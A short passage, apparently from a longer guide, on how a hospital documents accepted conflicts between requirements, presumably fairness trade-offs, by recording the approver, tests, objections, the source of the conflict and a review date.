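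In each entry, the hospital should name the person who approved it, link to the tests and include any objections. It should also record whether the conflict comes from mathematics, current methods or the hospital's own design. If better methods could reduce the conflict, the hospital should set a date to look for them. If the conflict comes from its own design, the hospital should explain why it didn't choose a different one.
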